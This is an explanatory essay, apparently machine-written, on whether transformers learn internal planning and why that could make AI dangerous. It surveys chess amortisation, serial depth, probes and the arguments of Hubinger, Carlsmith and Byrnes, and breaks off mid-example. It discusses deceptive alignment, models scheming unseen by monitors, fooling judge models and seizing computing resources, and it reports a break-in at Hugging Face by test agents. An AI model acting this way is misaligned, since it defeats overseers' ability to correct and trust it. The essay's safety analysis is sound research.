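# Learned planning in large transformers and the risk of dangerous agency

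## What planning over abstract variables is, and how a transformer could do it

Learned planning is planning that a neural network acquires in training, without a programmer writing a planning algorithm for it. The subject matters mainly because of transformers, the type of network used in almost all large language models. A transformer is trained on the narrow task of predicting the next item in a sequence from the items before it. But much of its training data, such as stories, game records and computer code, comes from people who were pursuing goals. A network might predict their next step better if it represented those goals and how they planned to reach them.

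Researchers do not yet know whether transformers plan internally, or how far ahead, and the answer matters for safety. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that a model able to plan without writing anything down could scheme without alerting the people or programs that monitor its output. Such a model may plan over abstract variables rather than single steps. An abstract variable, such as "reach the blue room", is an internal quantity that stands for many concrete situations or steps at once.

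### The parts of a planner

Planning means choosing actions by predicting where they lead and comparing the outcomes with a goal. It requires a model of consequences, a goal, a source of candidate plans and a rule for choosing among them. For example, someone catching a train in an unfamiliar town wants to be on the platform by six (the goal), thinks of two routes (the candidate plans), roughly estimates how long each will take (the model), and picks the one more likely to get her there on time (the rule).

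In symbols, let s be the present situation, C the set of candidate plans, P(o | s, p) the probability that plan p leads to outcome o, and V(o) the value of that outcome by the planner's goal. Then

best plan = arg max over p in C of Σₒ P(o | s, p) · V(o)

where "arg max" picks out the plan with the highest score. If catching the train is worth 1 and missing it 0, a shortcut that works 60% of the time scores 0.6 and the main road, at 90%, scores 0.9. She takes the main road. A weather model has the P and no V, so it forecasts and chooses nothing. A thermostat has a goal and a rule but predicts nothing.

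Definitions of planning differ on how explicit the model of consequences must be. The reinforcement-learning textbook chapter *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods* reserves the term for computations that take a model of the environment as input and produce or improve a policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation. That definition fits hand-built planners but fits poorly with a network that learned everything from experience and has no separate component that could be called a model. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) therefore uses a looser definition, in which an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions, however it makes the predictions. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin et al., 2025) emphasizes considering alternatives,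 and describes a good planner as one that looks ahead and also keeps several possible futures open before committing to one.

### From memorised plans to search

A system can behave like a planner without doing any of this when it acts. The forum dialogue *Context-dependent consequentialism* describes a range of systems, from a program that repeats a memorised sequence of actions to one that works out every action on the spot by reasoning back from a target outcome. Systems in between have memorised higher-level patterns, which carry over to new situations as long as these resemble the old ones in some abstract way.

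The middle of the range is called amortised planning. A network uses learned patterns to produce a planner's answers without searching at the time of use. The heavy computation happens once, in advance, and all later uses rely on the result.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, pushed this a long way in chess. They took 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, a chess engine that searches through future moves, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position. That gave 15.3 billion estimates, on which they trained transformers of up to 270 million parameters. To play, their program runs the network once for every legal move and takes the one with the highest expected result:

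chosen move = arg max over legal moves a of E[Z | s, a]

Here Z is the win percentage, and the expectation is over the network's own predictions. This formula keeps the candidates, the goal and the choosing rule from the general formula, but it has no explicit model of consequences. No part of the program plays a move forward to look at the reply, so the network has to estimate from the position what Stockfish found by searching.

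The largest network reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2895 against humans on the site Lichess and solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in training, so memorised positions cannot account for the score. The network still falls short of Stockfish, which, at the settings that produced the training data, solved 99.8% of the puzzles and was over 400 rating points stronger against other chess programs.

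Neither playing against this network nor knowing its rating can settle whether it plans. Its designers gave it no explicit search, but its 16 layers leave room for some look-ahead inside. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) had already asked, in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, what to call a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly. Most definitions of planning depend on the mechanism, look-ahead, rather than the effect, foresight. They measured the effect, looking for agents that cope with new situations, learn from little data and do better when given more time to think. Bush and colleagues later objected that complicated learned heuristics might produce the same signs.

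A harder behavioural test is to give the system obstacles it has never met. One participant in *Context-dependent consequentialism* argues that stored answers are least useful against such obstacles, and that a system which gets past many different ones must be planning in the full sense. He concedes that this is not purely a test of behaviour, because the tester has to know the system's history to be sure that the obstacles are new. The other participant doubts the premise behind the test, because he thinks a system may become more capable by amortising more kinds of useful computation, without doing any more search than before.

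The chess result favours the second view, at least for chess. It is weaker evidence about domains that have no equivalent of Stockfish to label 15 billion examples. A system can also sit at different points of the range for different tasks. In the dialogue's example, a single system might choose its chess moves by looking ahead and its jokes by repeating ones it has heard.

### Abstraction over states and over time

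Search becomes slow when there are many possible plans to check. Suppose an agent moves about a building with five rooms and can go north, south, east or west at each step. There are 4²⁰ possible plans of 20 moves, or about 1.1 × 10¹². A computer checking a million plans a second would need nearly 13 days to check them all.

Now suppose the agent plans in rooms. A plan is a list of three subgoals (intermediate states to aim for), each chosen from the five rooms, so there are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 possible plans. The agent still has to turn the chosen plan into moves, but it can do this one leg at a time. If the legs are seven, seven and six moves long, it has to search at most 16,384 + 16,384 + 4,096 sequences. Together with the 125 plans, that makes about 37,000 candidates, some 30 million times fewer than before.

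This plan uses two kinds of abstraction. "In the blue room" is an abstraction over states, because it treats every spot in the room as the same. "Go to the blue room" is an abstraction over time, because it stands for however many moves the trip takes. Together they reduce the number of alternatives and shorten the plan, so the planner has to think only three steps ahead instead of 20.

To get this saving, the agent needs a second model of consequences, at the level of rooms, that represents roughly which rooms connect and how much effort each trip takes. If that model leaves out a locked door, the best plan on the list will fail when the agent tries to carry it out. A network that learns to plan this way therefore also has to learn good abstractions, which are ones whose omissions seldom matter.

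### What a transformer computes

A transformer works on tokens, which in a language model are words or pieces of words. Tokens can also represent other material, such as a chess position, which Ruoss and colleagues write as a string of 77 tokens. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (1,024 of them in the largest chess network), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers.

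Each layer performs two operations. The first, attention, lets each position in the sequence receive information from other positions, weighted by how relevant they are. In language models, a position can receive information only from itself and earlier positions. The second, a small feed-forward network, processes the vector at each position separately. Both operations add their results to the vector instead of replacing it. The running total at each position is called the residual stream, and every later layer reads from it. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. One run from input to next-token prediction is called a forward pass. To write text, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again.

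During training, an algorithm compares the prediction with the token that really came next and adjusts the network's parameters to reduce

loss = −log P(next token | tokens so far)

averaged over a huge collection of text. The loss has no term for planning. If planning arises, it arises because it lowers the loss somewhere, or because a later stage of training rewards results that planning helps to bring about.

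A transformer's architecture permits planning over abstract variables. In the building with five rooms, early layers might infer the agent's location from the tokens and write "blue room" or "red room" into the residual stream as possible subgoals, each as its own direction in the vector space. Middle layers could score these subgoals against the goal, and late layers could translate the highest-scoring one into the next move. On the next pass, attention can retrieve results computed at earlier positions, so the network need not start from nothing at every token. A network that actually ran such a search internally would be a learned optimiser, a trained system that searches for options that score well on an objective of its own.

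### Plans in activations and plans in text

Latent planning is planning that takes place in a network's activations, the intermediate numbers of a forward pass. A reasoning model can instead plan in writing, by producing a chain of thought before its answer. Each token of that chain goes back into the network's first layer as input.

Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A\**, trained a transformer to do the second by writing out the steps of A-star, a standard search algorithm, token by token. The output records each state the search adds to its tree or removes, so anyone can inspect the search. After further training, the transformer found the best solution to 93.7% of unseen puzzles in Sokoban, a game of pushing boxes onto targets, and needed up to 26.8% fewer search steps than the A-star program it had learned from.

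A transformer can carry out a longer chain of reasoning by writing tokens than it can within a single forward pass. Within a forward pass, information moves up through the layers or along to later tokens, but never back down, so a computation whose steps each depend on the one before must finish within the available layers. Writing a token removes this limit because a result from the top layer can be passed back to the bottom layer as input.

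Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned this into a measurement. They count the longest chain of elementary operations that a model can carry out between one readable token and the next. For Google's Gemma 3 models their upper bounds run from 4,490 operations in the smallest they examined to 11,662 in the largest. These are not steps of a plan. Most of the count comes from adding up long lists of numbers, as an approximate formula from Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, makes plain:

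depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d the length of the vectors and S the length of the sequence; the half-brackets mean rounding up. For a network the size of the chess transformer, with 16 layers, vectors of 1,024 numbers and about 79 tokens, the formula gives 16 × 64 = 1,024. Doubling the number of layers would double this result, while doubling the length of the vectors would add only 64. This makes a transformer well suited to comparing many candidates in parallel, but poorly suited to following any one of them far into the future.

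Complexity theory supports the same conclusion. If some widely believed conjectures hold, ordinary algorithms can efficiently solve some problems that shallow circuits of reasonable size cannot. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that one such problem is planning in Markov decision processes, a standard model of acting under uncertainty. They infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one forward pass.

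The argument is sound, but the limit it sets is loose. It applies to problems that grow without bound, so it doesn't give a number of steps for any particular network. A shallow circuit can also compute anything if it is large enough to hold a table of every answer, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues have to cap the circuit's size. A real network cannot store the whole table, but it can store many useful patterns, and amortised planning relies on them. Abstraction loosens the limit further, since a plan of three subgoals needs a much shorter chain of steps than a plan of 20 moves.

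Some newer designs raise the limit. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a looped transformer, which gains depth without writing more tokens by passing its activations through the same block of layers repeatedly. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future ...*, reported that OpenAI uses the method in part of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. Raschka, who writes about how such models work, explains that reusing layers adds hidden computation before each token but does not by itself remove the chain of thought. This corrects Kahn's account, which suggests that looping leaves the final answer as the only readable output. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. By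 their measure, depth has grown only slowly in models whose designs are public.

Depth is at best a rough guide to what a model can do without written reasoning, though. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, an analysis published on a forum, estimates that the length of task Astra completes half the time without written reasoning is probably 15 to 40 minutes. Its authors' earlier median forecast was that such horizons could pass seven minutes by 2028. They call the new estimate rough because few of their tasks are too hard for Astra.

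### Probes and interventions

Anyone can read a plan written in text, though the text may not show the whole plan. Finding a plan in activations requires tools, and researchers mainly use two.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read some quantity from a network's activations. A linear probe, the usual kind, computes a score wₖ · g for each possible answer k, where g is the vector of activations and wₖ is a vector of learned weights, and returns the answer with the highest score. If a probe can predict from the activations at the first move which room the agent will enter ten moves later, those activations contain that information in some form.

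Being able to predict a future token from a model's activations does not prove that the model planned it. Hanna and Ameisen describe a hypothetical model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. When it has just written 4, a probe could very likely predict that 8 will come two tokens later, even though the model only adds two each time and has no plan. Because the sequence is regular, the probe itself can learn to associate the 4 in the activations with 8, so the model doesn't have to represent the 8 in advance.

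Ustaomeroglu and colleagues describe two more general problems with probes. A probe's accuracy reflects both what the network represents and what the probe itself has learned to compute, and a probe can also detect information that the network never uses. To address the first problem, Bush and colleagues also train probes on the raw picture of the game board. If the probes on the activations do much better, the network has computed something that the probe could not easily have computed from the picture alone. This comparison doesn't show whether the network uses that information.

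To test whether a network uses a variable, researchers change its activations during a run and watch what it does. Suppose the residual stream seems to hold "blue room", and researchers replace it with "red room" without changing the input. If the agent then heads for the red room by a sensible route, the network was using that variable to choose its moves. If nothing changes, either the network wasn't using the variable or it keeps a second copy elsewhere. Controls also matter, because a large enough disturbance will change almost any network's behaviour. Hanna and Ameisen therefore compared their interventions with the same changes made to randomly chosen parts of the activations.

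To count as a plan, a representation must also shape the steps that lead to its goal. In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" when it reaches the word "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. Hanna and Ameisen do not count this as planning, because the word in between, "is", would have been the same without that representation.

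Passing this test still doesn't show that an agent meets the whole definition. An agent could head for the blue room out of habit, with an internal representation of "blue room" controlling all its moves, without ever having compared that room with another. To demonstrate comparison, researchers have to show that the network evaluates alternatives, for instance that it rejects a route that looks attractive but leads nowhere in favour of a longer one that works.

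## Why learned planning could make a predictor dangerous

A system can plan without being dangerous. A satellite navigation device plans routes, but it is harmless because it can choose only among roads and its task ends when the driver arrives. The worry about language models is that training might produce, before anyone notices, a planner that can choose among a much wider range of actions and works towards a goal nobody gave it. This worry rests on five premises.

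1. Training rewards planning. Planning has to pay off, through better predictions or through rewards in a later stage of training. It also has to beat stored habits that would do the same job more cheaply.
2. The planner is general. It has to work on many kinds of problem, including ones absent from its training, and draw on what the network knows about people, computers and institutions. A network that can plan only chess moves fails this premise however well it plays.
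3. The planner comes to serve a goal that its makers did not choose. The goal has to last long enough to guide many actions, and it has to differ from the intended goal in some situation that matters. A planner that works only towards whatever its user typed does not meet this premise, though a malicious user could still misuse it.
4. Most such goals favour gaining resources and avoiding correction. Extra resources have to help with the goal, and the system has to know of ways to get them.
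5. Overseers cannot see the problem in time. The planning has to take place in activations that nobody can yet read, or in written reasoning that leaves out the important part, or too fast for people to react.

The argument needs all five premises, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. If each premise had an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance of all five holding would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Evidence for one premise may not support the others. For example, finding planning inside a network trained on a board game supports the claim that training rewards planning, but it is not evidence that the network has a goal its makers didn't choose.

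### Five routes to goal-directed behaviour

Language models output text, and it isn't obvious how they could come to pursue goals in the world. Alignment researchers have described at least five ways this could happen.

The simplest way for prediction to lead to action is for the model to imitate an agent. The training data contains the words of people who were pursuing goals, and a model that continues those words produces goal-directed text, which becomes action if a program carries out the commands in it. A model can also work backwards from a result. Given "The website was online again at 8 pm because at 7 pm the engineer", it predicts an action that would have led to that result, and someone can then take that action. Or a separate program can use the model to predict the consequences of many possible actions and pick the action with the best predicted consequences.

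In the other two routes, the network itself becomes goal-directed. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour preceded a reward, can turn a predictor into a system that selects outputs for their results. It may build on planning the model had already learned, or create planning from scratch. A model may also learn to plan because planning improves its predictions, and this planning may carry over to new situations in ways nobody foresaw.

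These routes differ in how easily an overseer could find the goal. When a model imitates someone, works backwards from a result or serves an outside program, the goal usually appears in the prompt or in the program's code. After reinforcement learning, or if the model plans for the sake of its predictions, the goal may exist only in the network's weights. Developers often combine routes by training a model on text, applying reinforcement learning, and then running the result inside a program that gives it tools.

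### Imitating a planner and planning in order to predict

To predict the next move in a recorded chess game well, a model may work out how White could force checkmate, because White wants to win. That plan serves White's goal, and on Black's turn the model has to plan for Black. The danger of such planning depends on whom the model imitates and what its output controls. The risk is small if the model imitates a trustworthy person and greater if it imitates an untrustworthy one, but imitation alone gives no reason to expect plans cleverer than a person's.

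A model that planned in order to predict better would have the same goal whatever the text was about. A model reading a long detective novel can't work on every detail, so it needs some way to select which details to analyse and which to carry forward. It might follow fixed rules, or it might estimate how much each option would help its later predictions and choose accordingly. The second method would be planning, with internal operations as the actions. If it improved predictions across many texts, training would tend to favour it.

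This is the most speculative of the five routes, and ordinary training on text partly limits it. The next word comes from the document whatever the model predicted, so the model cannot make its task easier by steering the text. Training rewards it for understanding plans and organising its own computation, but gives it no practice at changing the world. Reinforcement learning provides that practice, because the model's outputs affect what happens next and what reward it receives.

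### Learned optimisers and the goals they acquire

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) explains how training could produce a planner with the wrong goal. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside the system. A training algorithm fits this definition, since it searches for network parameters that give a low loss. If it finds a network that runs a search of its own, that network is a second optimiser with its own objective. Programmers write the training algorithm's objective but not the learned optimiser's, which is one that happened to produce good performance in training.

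Their example is an agent that learns to find its way through mazes in which every door is red. The programmers reward it for reaching doors:

O_base = 1 if the agent reaches a door, 0 otherwise

But the agent may have learned to pursue something else:

O_alt = 1 if the agent reaches something red, 0 otherwise

In the training mazes, the two objectives always give the same score, so reward can't distinguish them. They give different scores in a new maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors. There, an agent with the second objective will walk competently past the door to a red object, because its skill at navigating has carried over even though the intended goal has not.

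Hubinger and colleagues compare this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced brains that pursue other things. Some people, for example, decide not to have children. The analogy shows that an optimisation process can produce an optimiser with different goals, but Hubinger and colleagues warn against relying on it too heavily.

A more worrying possibility is deceptive alignment. A learned optimiser might understand the training objective and score well on it only because doing so serves a different goal of its own, for example by preventing further changes to the network. Such a system would also have reason to behave well in safety tests. Good behaviour would then no longer be evidence of a good goal, which would help to make the fifth premise true.

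Whether a system counts as an optimiser depends on its internal structure. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because the person who designed it did the searching. Nor is a chess network that produces strong moves from stored patterns alone, however well it plays. A system built entirely from learned patterns could still head for red objects, so the third premise can hold without any internal search. Search would add flexibility, since a system that looks for new ways to reach its objective can pursue it in situations for which it has no stored pattern. The paper assumes that search gives a system a coherent objective, but concedes in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for one. It also says that researchers have a very poor understanding of which conditions produce learned optimisers.

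### Why different goals can call for the same steps

The fourth premise comes from an idea that the philosopher Nick Bostrom named instrumental convergence. Many different final goals make the same intermediate steps useful, such as staying in operation, acquiring resources and improving one's own abilities. Suppose one key opens four of the five rooms in a building, and the fifth has no lock. An agent has a reason to get the key if it wants to enter any of the four locked rooms, and it has a reason to avoid being switched off whichever of the five it wants to enter.

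Power would be useful for most goals, but a system will seek it only if it notices the opportunity, judges that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and risks, and has a goal that permits the step. Someone hurrying to a station could improve her chances of catching the train by stealing a car, but most travellers don't even consider it, because wanting to catch a train normally means wanting to catch it by ordinary means. A system's goal might have similar limits. Suppose a system was rewarded for solving mathematical problems and never had a chance in training to obtain more computers. Its rewards would fit both the goal of solving problems by thinking about them and the goal of solving them by any means available, but only the second goal would lead it to seize computers.

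*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) makes planning an explicit condition of its argument. The argument concerns systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They use models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Those models represent fairly accurately what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people.

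In the remaining steps of Carlsmith's argument, developers will have strong reasons to build and deploy such systems, but building ones that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to deploy. Some deployed systems will then seek power in ways that cause great damage, and humanity will eventually lose control permanently, which would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith assigns a probability to each step. He does not assume that an AI maximises a utility function, so his argument can apply to inconsistent or imperfect planners. He also warns that unclear ideas about agency are among the most likely reasons an argument like his would mislead.

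A program that prompts a model to plan in writing would satisfy Carlsmith's planning condition as well as a planner hidden in the model's activations would. Latent planning matters because it could appear without anyone intending it and would be harder to detect. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which maps Carlsmith's steps onto its own list of claims, adds a precondition relevant to detection, that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Without this knowledge, a system could hardly behave well in training while holding back other plans until it was in use.

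### What a general agent must have learned

A planner needs to predict consequences. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to reach a wide enough variety of goals must have learned a model of its environment, whether or not its designers gave it one.

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two possible actions. When the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). These probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other in a finite number of steps. The agent sees the whole state and always takes the same action given the same history and goal.

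A simple goal requires the agent to bring about some state now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can be joined into a sequence, and a goal can allow several alternative sequences. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine, by taking a fixed series of actions that each have the right result, or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, the robot has to weigh how likely the repair is to fail against how hard the engineer will be to find. The depth n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

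The theorem assumes only that the agent is competent. For every goal up to depth n,

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) · P(best possible agent succeeds)

where δ is the allowed failure rate. Anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can then work out an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The method is to give the agent either-or goals and see which alternative it pursues. Say a tester wants to know how often a door opens when the agent pushes it. She offers two alternatives: the door opens at most k times in 100 pushes, or it opens more than k times. The agent must commit to one with its first action. If it prefers "more than k" until k reaches about 70 and then switches, the tester can infer that the door opens roughly 70% of the time.

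For an event with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error bound is about 0.24 at depth 11 and 0.07 at depth 101. The bound is less informative for rare events. At depth 101, it is about 0.015 for an event with a probability of 0.01, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may have learned nothing about that event. Richens and colleagues also proved that nobody can recover a useful model from an agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes. In their experiments, the error shrank at about the predicted rate of 1/√n as agents learned to reach deeper goals, even when the agents badly violated the competence assumption.

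The theorem implies that a system general enough to meet the second premise, at least in environments like these, must have a model of consequences. The system need not search that model, however. The proof shows that the agent's choices contain the information, and a huge store of learned responses could contain it too. The theorem also doesn't explain where goals come from, because the tester supplies every goal in the proof.

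The theorem's assumptions are strict. It requires every state to be reachable from every other, which rules out irreversible events such as being switched off for good, one of the events that matter most to the threat argument. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random, and to less general agents. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use "world model" for anything from a predictor of states to a video generator. In the theorem, the term means only the transition probabilities, which do not directly describe what the agent understands or wants.

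### The predictor as a simulator of characters

Some researchers doubt that a predictor can have goals of its own. The forum writer janus popularised this view in the 2022 essay *Simulators*, and Murray Shanahan, a researcher on AI and cognition, has similarly described chatbots as playing roles. A language model can write both sides of a quarrel and give each speaker different aims. On this view, the aims belong to the characters, and the model has no preference about how the quarrel ends. If that is right, the third premise fails for the network as a whole, because a character's goal disappears when the text moves on.

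A character's goal can still do harm. If a character in the text decides to break into a computer and a program runs the character's commands, the break-in happens whether or not the underlying network has that goal. Developers also use further training to give a model the same personality in every conversation, so the character's goals, good or bad, persist from one prompt to the next.

The simulator view best fits a model trained only on text, and it fits less well the more reinforcement learning has shaped the model. A model trained only on text has to be able to continue the words of a lazy person as readily as those of an ambitious one. Reinforcement learning that rewards only outputs that succeed at some task pushes the whole network towards one kind of behaviour, so it becomes less useful to separate the simulator from the agent it simulates.

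### Whether planning can stay within familiar contexts

Even a model with a lasting goal might pursue it only in certain ways. In the dialogue *Context-dependent consequentialism*, Gillen and mattmacdermott discuss an AI that can carry out a six-month research project in machine learning. They argue about whether the AI would try to break into a server if the project needed more GPUs, the chips that run AI models.

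Mattmacdermott thinks an AI could know exactly how to break into a server without ever using that knowledge in its plans. He distinguishes the breadth of a system's knowledge from the breadth of its planning. The AI may have learned to combine human researchers' tactics in new ways, and if breaking into servers was not among those tactics, it won't consider doing so. This is different from considering the idea and rejecting it because of a rule.

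Gillen replies that doing research trains a system to overcome this separation. Researchers constantly find that they lack something, look for ways to get it and then return to their plan. For the separation to hold, an AI that has practised this in thousands of situations would have to fail to apply it in one more. He claims that any truly new six-month project would include more than ten steps that are further from the training data than the search for GPUs is.

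Mattmacdermott has no refutation, but he doubts that knowledge is equally available in every context. Some language models can name Tom Cruise's mother but, given her name, cannot name her son. A planner built on such a network might find a fact easily in one context and miss it in another. He also imagines training an AI to favour one researcher's style, and expects this to change which ideas it considers but not its goal. Gillen accepts that this could happen but doubts that it would last. An AI that noticed it rarely had certain kinds of ideas might deliberately practise having them, and so remove a restriction its makers were relying on.

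Much depends on what counts as far from the training data. Both participants judge this intuitively, but it depends on how a particular network generalises, which neither of them can state. Gillen's strongest point is that useful autonomy and dangerous initiative both rely on the skill of getting round obstacles. But a system could have that skill without tending to use it harmfully, and only observations of real systems, such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents, can show how often the two go together.

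### From learned habits to lasting goals

A related objection is that training rewards strengthen particular responses in particular situations, so they may produce a collection of conflicting habits. Many human motives are like this. Someone may be patient with her children and impatient in traffic without pursuing one overall goal in both places. The third premise holds only if such habits combine into a goal that guides the system across situations.

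*Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency* describes one way this might happen, in a network that learns to play platform games, where a character jumps between ledges and avoids enemies. At first the network has only reflexes, such as jumping when something flies at it. Then the height of the jump starts to vary between levels, so the network learns to measure it and adjust. Next, several features vary at once. For example, jumping may also fire a shot, which is a problem near fragile vases. Soon there are too many combinations for the network to memorise a response to each.

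At this stage the network has to develop new habits itself, so it needs a standard for which habits are better, and that standard acts as a goal. Trying things out in the game can be fatal, so the network does better if it tests them on an internal model first, and a model that includes the immediate surroundings can support planning. From then on, according to the essay, planning tends to become dominant. It leads the system into unfamiliar situations where planning works but habits fail, so further training gives planning more influence.

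The essay describes itself as highly speculative and says its details are probably wrong. Its main contribution is the idea that planning should spread where new combinations arise faster than training can store answers to them. The chess transformer in the previous section shows how much a network can store when trained on billions of labelled examples. The essay's argument also requires the internal standard to stay the same from one game to the next. A network could instead learn a separate standard for each kind of task, and then planning would spread without producing a single lasting goal.

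Evidence from existing models may not settle this question for everyone. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* grants that empirical studies support the critics, but argues that those studies concern a different kind of system from the one in the threat argument. Critics answer that anyone who reasons from humans to future AI has to show that the same mechanism operates in both. That demand is fair, and it applies equally to anyone who infers from today's models that later ones will be safe.

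### Imitation against reinforcement learning

*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026) accepts that current language models are mostly benign. It warns about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. Byrnes asks how any AI could found a company and run it successfully for years, which random actions would never achieve. He finds only two explanations that work in practice. One is consequentialism, by which he means having desires about the future and searching for actions that fulfil them. The other is imitation, in which the AI predicts what a skilled person would do and then does it.

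He thinks consequentialism makes a system ruthless by default, because the search allows any means of meeting the objective. Even a rule against lying tends to become a rule against getting caught. Reinforcement learning and planning algorithms both work this way, and he thinks nobody yet knows how to make them reliably kind. A system trained by imitation isn't ruthless by default, because most of the people who wrote its training data weren't ruthless.

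Byrnes credits the abilities of language models almost entirely to imitation in pretraining, the initial training on text. The *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* describes the consequentialism that later training adds as a "thin layer". He therefore excludes today's language models from his warning in *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, though he says only that they are "not primarily" systems that choose actions by reinforcement learning and search.

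He still expects superintelligence to be ruthless, however it comes about. In his view, if language models keep relying on imitation, they will never get far beyond what humans already know, and developers will turn to another kind of AI that can. If someone does find a way to take language models that far, it will be by making them consequentialists. He thinks the switch to another kind of AI is more likely.

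Byrnes argues that imitating humans would not enable language models to invent one new field after another without human input. He imagines sealing millions of models in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans starting from the Stone Age invented writing, science and industry without outside help. To do the same, he argues, the models would have to choose which new ideas to keep based on whether those ideas worked. As the models kept learning from the results, the influence of the original human text would fade. His claim is about repeated invention, so a model that solves a single hard problem does not refute it.

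In the comments on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, one reader points out that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training. Another thinks there is a more than 50% chance that a capable planner would stay decent if it were trained to have a good character and this training were repeated as it learned. Byrnes replies that such training works because, in human writing, a promise to be honest usually comes before honest words. The further a model drifts from that writing, the less reason there is to expect honest words to follow the promise. He says that using a fixed second model as a judge wouldn't solve the problem, because a powerful learner would find ways to fool it.

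The weakest part of Byrnes's argument is his claim that there are only two ways to achieve impressive feats. When a reader questions this, he adds conventional programming, which he doubts could lead to superintelligence, and says he would probably have heard of any other way. That is little support for a conclusion about all possible designs. His step from consequentialism to ruthlessness also assumes that the AI searches over every available means, an assumption mattmacdermott disputes.

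The same reader asks whether Byrnes would change his mind if models stayed benign after reinforcement learning came to dominate their training. Byrnes answers that the test is whether reinforcement learning has made the effects of pretraining irrelevant, not how much computing it uses. Until developers build a model where it has, good behaviour in existing models will, in his view, count for little against his prediction.

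## A sequence model that learned the subgoals of the agents it was trained on

Byrnes and his critics disagree about what happens when reinforcement learning takes over from imitation. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues at Google (2025) studied both stages in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, using worlds small enough that they knew every agent's goal. They trained networks from scratch to predict the next action of goal-seeking agents, without giving the networks the agents' goals. They then found those goals in the networks' activations and used them to steer the networks and to train an agent on a harder task.

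The networks learned from records of what goal-seeking agents observed and did. These records are far smaller and tidier than the text that language models learn from.

### Why prediction rewards inferring a goal

Suppose an observer watches an agent that is heading for either a red cell or a blue one, and at first thinks the two equally likely. An agent heading for red would step east with probability 0.9, and one heading for blue would do so with probability 0.3. The agent steps east three times. By Bayes' rule,

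P(red | three steps east) = (0.5 × 0.9³) / (0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.3³) = 0.729 / 0.756 ≈ 0.96

This estimate improves the next prediction. Before the first step, the observer gives "east" a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. After three steps east, the probability is about 0.88. If the agent then steps east again, the loss is −ln 0.88, or about 0.13. An observer who ignored the first three steps would still predict east with probability 0.6, for a loss of 0.51.

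Training that reduces the loss therefore pushes a network to keep a running estimate of the agent's goal, even though the data contains no mention of it. The agent keeps the same goal for many steps, so this estimate is an abstract variable that covers all of those steps.

Estimating an agent's goal is different from planning to reach it, because the observer needs to know how agents that want red tend to move but doesn't have to choose any actions. The first steps towards a red cell and a green one may also be identical, so however much it is trained, a network that sees only past moves can't tell which cell the agent wants until later moves reveal it.

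### When a predictor starts to act

In 2021, Lili Chen, Kevin Lu and colleagues introduced Decision Transformer, an early design for turning a predictor into an agent. They trained a transformer on records of situations and actions, each marked with the total reward still to come. To get good play, a user enters a high total, and the network produces actions like those that preceded high totals in the data.

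In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) warned that predictors used in this way can mistake their own actions for evidence about the world. In their example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens that box. When the model only watches, it can correctly infer the prize's location from the expert's choice.

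Now the model has to choose, and nobody tells it where the prize is. It picks box 1 at random. In its training data, whoever opened box 1 found the prize there, so it becomes certain of winning:

P(prize in box 1 | someone opened box 1) = 1

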